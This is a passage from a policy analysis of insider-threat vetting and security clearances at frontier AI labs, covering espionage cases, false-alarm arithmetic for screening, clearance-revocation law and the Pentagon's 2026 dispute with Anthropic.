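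Nationality rules would have done little in this case. As a permanent resident, Alfozan was not a "foreign person" under export law, so an order like the one Anthropic received in June would not have covered him. He also had a US citizenship interview scheduled for 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. If he had waited a few months before doing anything suspicious, he might have passed a citizenship check too.

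A review of his foreign contacts might have raised questions. His public profile listed him as a partner at a Riyadh venture capital firm, and prosecutors say a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. But business ties and job offers from home are legal, and many honest immigrants have them. The search of the room and the camera produced much stronger evidence than a list of contacts could have.

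### Spies and leakers who held clearances

Government vetting has failed too. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who became a British subject in 1942, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos as part of a British team and gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb. British security officials had cleared him despite reports that he was a communist, and US officials relied on Britain's assurance. He confessed in 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet messages that pointed to him, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

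Fuchs's case shows that if the United States accepted British vetting of lab researchers, it would also inherit British mistakes. A rule restricting access to US citizens would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, along with the rest of the British team.

Jack Teixeira, who was born in the United States and had a Top Secret clearance, maintained computer networks for the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He leaked classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, to an online chat group. He pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Teixeira was not spying for a foreign state. He apparently wanted to impress his friends, so checks for foreign relatives and bank accounts would have been of little use.

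His supervisors had noticed him reading intelligence that had nothing to do with his job. They told him to stop but left him with access. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it vetted its engineers carefully and then let all of them read everything.

More intensive checks can also miss people. Aldrich Ames, an American-born CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. These cases show that cleared people can betray secrets, but they do not show that vetting is useless, since nobody can count the spies who failed a background check or never applied because they expected to fail.

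### What spy statistics can tell a lab

The Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, keeps a database of Americans who have committed espionage. Katherine Herbig's 2017 study of the database covers 209 people since 1947. Most were born in the United States, although naturalised citizens made up a larger share of cases after 1990.

A lab cannot use these figures to compare citizens with foreigners, because the database covers Americans. Also, most people with access to US secrets are citizens, so one would expect most people who betray those secrets to be citizens too.

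By contrast, immigrants were heavily overrepresented in a broader count by Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He identified 1,485 people involved in espionage or related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. About 60 percent were born abroad and 39 percent in the United States. Immigrants made up only about 8 percent of the population at the start of that period and 14 percent at the end.

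This is evidence of a difference in risk, but it has limits. "Born abroad" includes naturalised citizens, who can get clearances. The count also covers related crimes that may have nothing to do with stealing research, and investigators may look harder at immigrants. Most importantly, 890 foreign-born offenders over 30 years is about 30 a year in a population of tens of millions, so birthplace is very weak evidence of whether a particular researcher is a spy.

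### A hundred false alarms

Suppose a lab has 2,000 staff, two of whom secretly work for a foreign state. The lab uses a check that catches 80 percent of agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published reliable rates for real vetting.

On average, the check would catch 1.6 of the two agents and flag 5 percent of the 1,998 innocent staff, or about 100 people. So fewer than two in every 100 people flagged would be agents, even though the check sounds accurate.

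If the lab removed all 100 flagged employees from sensitive work, it would lose one in 20 of its staff. If it instead had one investigator spend two weeks on each case, the work would take about four years. Some of the staff would probably find out and resent it, especially if most of those flagged came from the same few countries.

The check would still be useful, because it would reduce the share of agents from one in 1,000 employees to about one in 4,700 among those who passed. But 0.4 agents would pass on average, and a lab that treated a pass as proof of loyalty might watch them less closely than before.

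The result depends heavily on how many agents there are. With 20 agents instead of two, the same check would catch 16 and wrongly flag 99 others, so about one in seven people flagged would be an agent. Broad vetting will therefore appeal more to officials who think foreign services have already placed many people in the labs.

A second, equally accurate check of everyone flagged would cut the false alarms to about five if its errors were independent of the first check's. In practice, they are unlikely to be independent. If the first check flags a researcher because her brother works for a foreign ministry, the second will probably flag her for the same reason.

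The lab could exclude all foreign nationals instead. In this example, 800 of the 2,000 staff are foreign nationals:

| Policy | Agents stopped, on average | Innocent staff affected |
|---|---|---|
| Check everyone once | 1.6 | About 100 flagged |
| Check everyone, then recheck those flagged independently | About 1.3 | About 5 still flagged |
| Exclude foreign nationals, if both agents are foreign | 2 | 798 excluded |
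| Exclude foreign nationals, if one agent is a US citizen | 1 | 799 excluded |

Screening for spies by citizenship flags about 40 percent of innocent staff. It could be worth using only where excluding someone has very little downside, or where a single spy could do enormous harm.

### Technology control plans

A lab can reduce the number of false alarms by vetting people closely only when their access justifies it. Companies that handle export-controlled technology already do this through technology control plans. Just Security lists the elements that the Bureau of Industry and Security looks for in such a plan:

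- commitment from management
- physical security
- information security
- personnel screening
- training
- self-evaluation.

Screening is only one part of the plan. An engineer who passed it could still be unable to open restricted files or enter restricted rooms. If someone broke the rules, the company's records would help it find out what happened and report a possible violation to the government.

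An aircraft manufacturer can log who opened a controlled drawing, but an AI lab needs different records because a model can write controlled information that was not in any file. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. These logs could also help in cases like that of Alfozan, who prosecutors say used an internal AI tool to look for information about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. The logs would need strong protection, because anyone who stole them would have the lab's most interesting questions and answers in one place.

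### Vetting by level of access

Just Security suggests three levels of vetting, depending on how much damage a person could do:

| What the employee can do | Suggested vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work without sensitive access | Check immigration status and look for the person's name on government restriction lists |
| Query unreleased models, or run weapons and cyber tests | Also review foreign travel, contacts, and business or financial ties |
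| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | Also use a detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from the government's clearance guidelines, and continuous checks |

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* similarly combines graduated vetting with monitoring and access controls. It comes from the Security Level 5 Task Force, which is working on how to protect AI systems from the most capable states. Monitoring matters at this level because a foreign intelligence service can approach someone years after they pass a background check, or recruit someone with a clean record.

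In the lab of 2,000, perhaps 40 people could move the model's weights. The same imperfect check would wrongly flag about two of them, few enough for the lab to investigate properly. The lab could also cut the 40 to 20 by removing access that people no longer used, which would make the weights safer without investigating anybody.

Some valuable secrets fall below the top level, where graded vetting is weaker. Ding took documents about data centres, and Alfozan allegedly recorded conversations in a room he wasn't supposed to enter. Neither needed to move a model's weights. A lab that spent its whole security budget on the 40 people with access to the weights would leave its research plans exposed to the other 1,960.

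Staff also change roles. If the Indian researcher on the team of ten moved from managing training data to running the servers that hold the weights, the lab would need to vet her again before giving her the new access. Otherwise, people's vetting levels would soon be based on their old jobs. The lab should apply the same check to an American who makes the same move, because the potential damage is the same.

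### Why secret checks are difficult in California

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act governs background checks by outside firms. A lab must get the person's written permission before a check, tell them what a routine inquiry covers, and offer them a copy of the report.

These protections make sense for ordinary jobs, because background reports contain mistakes and an applicant who never sees the report cannot correct them. They become a problem when the report explains why investigators suspect a link to a foreign intelligence service. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group told senators that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". An agent who read it could learn which contacts to hide and could warn the people who recruited him.

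The law is less of an obstacle once a lab has a specific suspicion, because the notice and permission rules exempt investigations of suspected wrongdoing by the employee. OpenAI would not have needed Alfozan's permission to find out who had planted the recorder. The law mainly hampers routine checks on people whom the company has no reason to suspect, which also produce the most false alarms.

Government help with vetting, which NSPM-11 allows, could keep sensitive findings from the lab. But an innocent employee might then find it even harder to learn about a mistake and correct it. If Congress overrides the California law for a few sensitive roles, it should give the people affected another way to challenge the result.

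### Should citizenship be a filter?

Supporters of a citizenship rule have good arguments. A foreign government controls its citizens' passports, can put pressure on their relatives at home, and can withhold records from US investigators. China's National Intelligence Law also requires citizens to support state intelligence work.

Foreign nationals may also find it easier to escape US punishment if they can go home to a government that will protect them. In 2019 prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with giving Saudi Arabia private information about users, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. One of them, the Saudi engineer Ali Alzabarah, had already left the United States. The United States and Saudi Arabia have no extradition treaty, which is also why prosecutors worry about Alfozan's release.

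However, the other Twitter employee, Ahmad Abouammo, was a US citizen, Fortune (2023) reported. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent, although it acquitted him of five of the fraud charges, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A citizenship rule would have stopped one of the two men:

| Person | Citizenship at the time | Outcome | Would a US-citizens-only rule have kept them out? |
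|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding | Chinese | Convicted in 2026 | Yes |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan | Saudi | Awaiting trial | Yes, unless he became a citizen |
| Ali Alzabarah | Saudi | Charged, but left the country | Yes |
| Ahmad Abouammo | US | Convicted in 2022 | No |
| Klaus Fuchs | British | Convicted in 1950 | Yes |
| Jack Teixeira | US | Convicted in 2024 | No |

The table makes the rule look better than it is, because it lists only people who got caught or face charges and omits the thousands of honest foreign researchers the rule would also exclude. The rule also treats a Canadian with no relatives abroad as riskier than a naturalised American whose parents work for a hostile government, even though pressure on relatives works just as well after the employee gets a US passport.

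A person's contacts, conduct and access seem to be better guides than citizenship to the risk they pose to a lab's own secrets. Nationality can still matter, because a researcher's ties to China may deserve closer attention than similar ties to Canada. But it should prompt questions about the individual rather than decide the outcome.

The balance is different for government secrets, because a few cleared Americans can often read them. A fixed citizenship rule is much harder to justify when no cleared American can replace a foreign engineer.

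### Does a clearance make its holder a target?

Foreign intelligence services look for people with access to secrets, and a clearance is a sign that someone has it. They can also target people whose clearance has ended. In 2017 a Chinese recruiter used LinkedIn to approach Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer whose Top Secret clearance had ended when he left government in 2012. Mallory sold him classified documents and later received a 20-year prison sentence.

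Applying for a clearance can itself create a risk. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on about 21.5 million people. US officials blamed China. The records included details of applicants' relatives, debts and past drug use, which a foreign intelligence service could use to choose whom to approach and how to pressure them.

But AI researchers are attractive targets even without clearances. The Beijing startup wanted Ding for his experience at Google, and the Saudi royal allegedly wanted Alfozan for an AI project. A clearance would probably add little to the danger for a well-known researcher who can already access a lab's most valuable models. It could matter more for a security engineer whom no foreign service had noticed.

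Clearances also bring some protection. Holders receive security training and must report suspicious approaches, so officials may learn of a recruitment attempt early, when the recruiter has only sent a friendly message on LinkedIn. A lab can reduce the extra risk by keeping its list of cleared staff private and telling those staff not to mention their clearances online. It should give the same training to uncleared staff with access to its most valuable secrets, since a foreign recruiter may well contact them first.

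## What power does a clearance give the government over a lab?

A clearance lets the government restrict for life what a lab employee can say, and courts rarely question a decision to revoke one. The restriction affects safety researchers most, because they may want to warn the public about the systems they discuss with officials. But the government can put far more pressure on a lab by means other than clearances, as its 2026 dispute with Anthropic showed.

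### Duties that outlast the job

The lifelong promise of secrecy in Standard Form 312 also covers doubtful cases. If a former employee is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask an official before she discloses it.

People with access to specially controlled intelligence sign a stricter agreement. They must submit any text that touches on that intelligence, even a novel, to the agency before showing it to an outsider. The agency agrees to respond within 30 working days, or about six weeks, so a researcher who wants to comment on a model's release could easily miss the debate.

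In 1977, former CIA officer Frank Snepp published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency for review. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, but the Supreme Court still ruled in 1980 that he had to hand over his earnings from it.

Under the contractor rules, the lab itself must get approval before it publishes information about a classified contract, even if the information is unclassified. If a lab learned from Navy work that its model misreads certain tables, it might need permission to publish the finding. The rule doesn't cover research the lab does outside the contract.

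Disclosing national defence information can bring up to ten years in prison for each offence under the Espionage Act. The law has no exception for leaks that serve the public interest.

### How officials take a clearance away

Officials can suspend a clearance while they investigate a concern, without holding a hearing first. To revoke it, they must normally give the employee written reasons. A contractor's employee can reply, hire a lawyer at her own expense and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. If she loses, she can appeal to a board that looks for errors in the decision and does not accept new evidence. An agency head can skip parts of this process by certifying that following them would endanger national security.

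Officials can also end an employee's access to classified information without revoking her clearance. They can end the contract, decide that she no longer needs the information, or stop inviting her to briefings. She has no right to appeal any of these decisions, so an employee who annoyed an agency could lose all access while keeping her clearance.

If the government revokes a company officer's clearance, the company could lose its eligibility for classified work, according to the National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*. A lab might have to replace the officer to avoid this, which gives officials some influence over who runs the lab.

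### Why courts seldom review the decision

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy base in Washington State that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance because of criminal convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints.

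In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the merits of the Navy's decision to deny Egan a clearance. The board could check only whether the Navy had actually denied the clearance, followed the required procedures and considered moving him to another job.

The majority opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, is based on the idea that a clearance decision is a prediction of whether someone might reveal secrets. Officials may refuse a clearance to someone who has done nothing wrong, for example because of close relatives in a hostile country. A board that weighed the evidence evenly would also undo the rule that officials refuse when in doubt.

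Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Fisher's *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* (2009), a study for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the case was originally about what Congress intended in a statute, although officials often cite it to claim broad presidential power. *Security-Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that courts should hear a case when the employee has independent evidence that officials violated her constitutional rights.

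The Trump administration's revocations are testing these limits. In March 2025 it revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. Judge Amir Ali called this "retribution" and ordered the government to restore the clearance (Bloomberg Government, *Judge Reinstates Whistleblower Lawyer Zaid’s Clearance*, 2025). His order still allowed officials to revoke it for other reasons through the normal process. The government appealed in January 2026 (Petrillo, Vandergriff and Moore, *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, 2025).

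In the same period, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms whose work he objected to, which is the closest precedent for pressure on a whole company. Four of the firms sued and won in the lower courts, while others promised free legal work to settle with him or to avoid an order. At the appeal in May 2026, a government lawyer argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason. According to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*, the lawyer's examples included race, religion and refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. If the courts accept this, a lab employee who lost a clearance for criticising the president would have no legal remedy.

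Even with a strong case, Zaid waited about ten months to get his access back, which is longer than many AI models stay current.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later chaired the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 they recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with the weapon.

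In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Robert Oppenheimer's clearance. Its charges covered his communist friends and relatives, false statements he had made to wartime security officers, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At the hearing in spring 1954, his lawyers could not see some of the classified documents that the commission's lawyer used. The FBI had also been listening to his conversations with his lawyers and passing on what it heard.

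The hearing board found J. Robert Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed, four to one, on 29 June 1954. It cited his character and associations and said it was not punishing him for his advice on the hydrogen bomb. His consulting contract was due to expire the next day, so the commission could have ended his access by letting it lapse. Many scientists concluded that the real purpose was to discredit him.

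In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

The case against Oppenheimer had some basis, since he admitted lying to security officers about a friend's suggestion of passing information to the Soviet Union. But officials had known about this for years and had renewed his clearance in 1947. An AI researcher's file may also contain a possible concern, such as past drug use or a relative abroad, that officials accepted when she applied but could reconsider after she became a critic.

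A recent case raises a similar suspicion. On 7 August 2026 the Pentagon revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who often criticises the administration. It accused him of giving a media outlet classified information about Air Force One. Kendall denies this and plans to sue, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). Zaid, who represents him, said the Pentagon had not specified which information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Kendall can hardly disprove an accusation that lacks details.

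### Can a cleared safety researcher still warn the public?

A cleared employee can publish her own findings as long as she uses only unclassified information, but it may be hard to separate what she knew before a briefing from what she learned in it. Suppose she tests the lab's next model and concludes that it could break into power companies' computer systems. She then reads a Secret government assessment that agrees with her. She can publish her results if the lab permits it, but she cannot reveal that the government shares her view. If her article matches the assessment too closely, an investigator might suspect that she copied it.

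A dated record of her results from before the briefing would help her show where they came from. Her Canadian colleague, who has never seen the assessment, could write the same article without this worry. A lab that cleared all its senior safety researchers would therefore lose some of its most independent voices.

If her concern is itself classified, she has a few protected routes:

| Route | What she can do | Main gap |
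|---|---|---|
| An agency's inspector general | Report lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or a danger to public safety | The office oversees the agency and cannot order a lab to delay a model |
| Congress's intelligence committees, through an inspector general | Report an "urgent concern" about an intelligence activity | The definition leaves out differences of opinion about public policy |
| A classification challenge | Argue that the information should not be classified, and appeal to a panel of several agencies | She must keep it secret in the meantime |
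| The press | Share unclassified information | The law does not protect her if she reveals secrets |

The exclusion of policy disagreements is a serious gap for AI safety. An agency hiding a failed test from Congress could well count as an urgent concern. A belief that the agency is using a model before anyone understands it looks more like a policy disagreement, even though it might matter more.

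Getting a complaint to Congress also depends on officials. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to forward it. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence initially withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent.

Federal law bars officials from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected report, and Congress extended this rule to contractors' employees in 2018. An employee who faces retaliation can complain to an inspector general but cannot sue over the merits of the clearance decision. The law covers staff of contractors and grantees, so it may not protect everyone at a lab. If an agency briefed a lab that had no contract or grant, the lab's employees could be bound to secrecy without being protected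 from retaliation.

Getting legal advice is also difficult, because a lawyer needs a clearance to hear the classified details. The lawyer Mark Zaid has represented the whistleblower in the Ukraine case, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). When the government revokes such a lawyer's clearance, it also weakens the position of his clients, who can no longer discuss classified details with him.

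In 2025, California passed SB 53, a law to protect certain lab employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The law could help a researcher whose evidence comes from the lab's own tests, but a state cannot permit her to reveal federal secrets.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The government's harshest action against a lab came in March 2026, when the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This was not a clearance decision, because the laws the Pentagon used govern what the government buys, not who may see classified information.

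Anthropic already had a Top Secret facility clearance, received after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its contracts barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to give up those two limits.

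At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

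The formal designations followed under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |
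| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The designation stays in force |

The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, which relied partly on the claim that Anthropic could secretly control Claude on military systems. The government later backed away from that claim. The court also noted that on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official was still exchanging contract drafts with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

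The appeals court, however, held by two votes to one that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude, as the law uses the word, simply by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but considered its motives irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

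On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

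For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals court's ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

A clearance did not protect Anthropic from the designation, and losing a clearance would probably have cost the company much less than the designation threatened to. But a company needs a government reason to hold a facility clearance, so an agency that cancels a lab's contracts may also remove the reason for its clearance.

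Access to intelligence can also serve as leverage. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI and national security. Nguyen, a former NSA official, describes the memorandum's offers of contracts and threat intelligence as incentives for labs, and the loss of contracts as the penalty. A lab that came to rely on classified warnings would have more to lose in a dispute with the government. An agency could reduce this risk by promising to continue urgent warnings whatever happened to the lab's contracts.

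### Who hears about the rules first?

Companies with cleared staff can learn about classified threats and tests that their competitors cannot ask about. A lab that knew roughly where the NSA set its cyber threshold could plan a release around it, while a rival would have to guess.

Smaller labs already complain about unequal access to the White House's unpublished framework for testing models. Only a handful of companies attended when officials presented it on 4 August 2026, according to a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but the source said officials had not clearly defined either term.

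The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This could spare their developers some work. But smaller and open-source labs worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, objects that nobody has published how the roughly 100 organisations with early access to restricted models qualified. She also wants developers to be able to appeal against decisions. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's treatment of Anthropic makes the framework voluntary in name only. The order behind the framework rules out a mandatory licence, but a lab that saw the June export controls shut down a competitor's models might not feel free to refuse.

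None of these critics shows that officials chose companies because they had cleared staff. The large labs also have better political contacts and the most capable models, either of which could explain the invitations. But clearances could make the gap harder to close. If a new developer started the process in December 2026 and waited as long as Anthropic did, it would get a Top Secret facility clearance in mid-2028.

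De Mooy proposes publishing the thresholds and keeping the test methods secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. Companies could look up which encryption strengths or computer speeds required a licence, while the government's assessments stayed classified. A published threshold would help every developer, including those with no cleared employees. Officials would probably have to describe abilities in general terms to avoid helping attackers.

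### Can a lab push back?

Defenders of clearances can reply that secrecy already gives the government an advantage, and that cleared staff reduce it. An official who says that classified evidence proves a model is dangerous can easily dismiss an outsider's doubts, but a cleared engineer can read the evidence and point out if the test used the wrong settings.

Such objections do not always succeed. Before the Iraq war, Energy Department experts disputed the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. They had the clearances and technical knowledge, but the Bush administration still used the tubes to argue for war. Investigators later found that the tubes were probably for rockets. The government may also overrule a cleared lab engineer who is right, and she could not then make the classified evidence public.

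Labs also have some bargaining power, because the government wants their models. The NSA has been using Anthropic's Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* points out that NSPM-11 allows waivers for cases like this. A small lab would have much less bargaining power if the government could easily replace its model.

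A lab can also refuse classified work or turn down a particular briefing, and no law requires its employees to apply for clearances. A lab that refused would lose some warnings and contracts, and it would still be subject to export controls and purchasing bans. But its leaders would keep more freedom to explain their decisions.

Suppose the NSA asks a lab to pause a line of research and offers to tell the chief executive why in a classified briefing. If she accepts, she can judge whether the reason is sound but cannot share it with her staff or the public. If she declines, she can truthfully say she has seen no evidence for a pause, but she may refuse a request she would have agreed to had she known the reason. She could first ask for an unclassified reason and accept the briefing only if she still can't decide.
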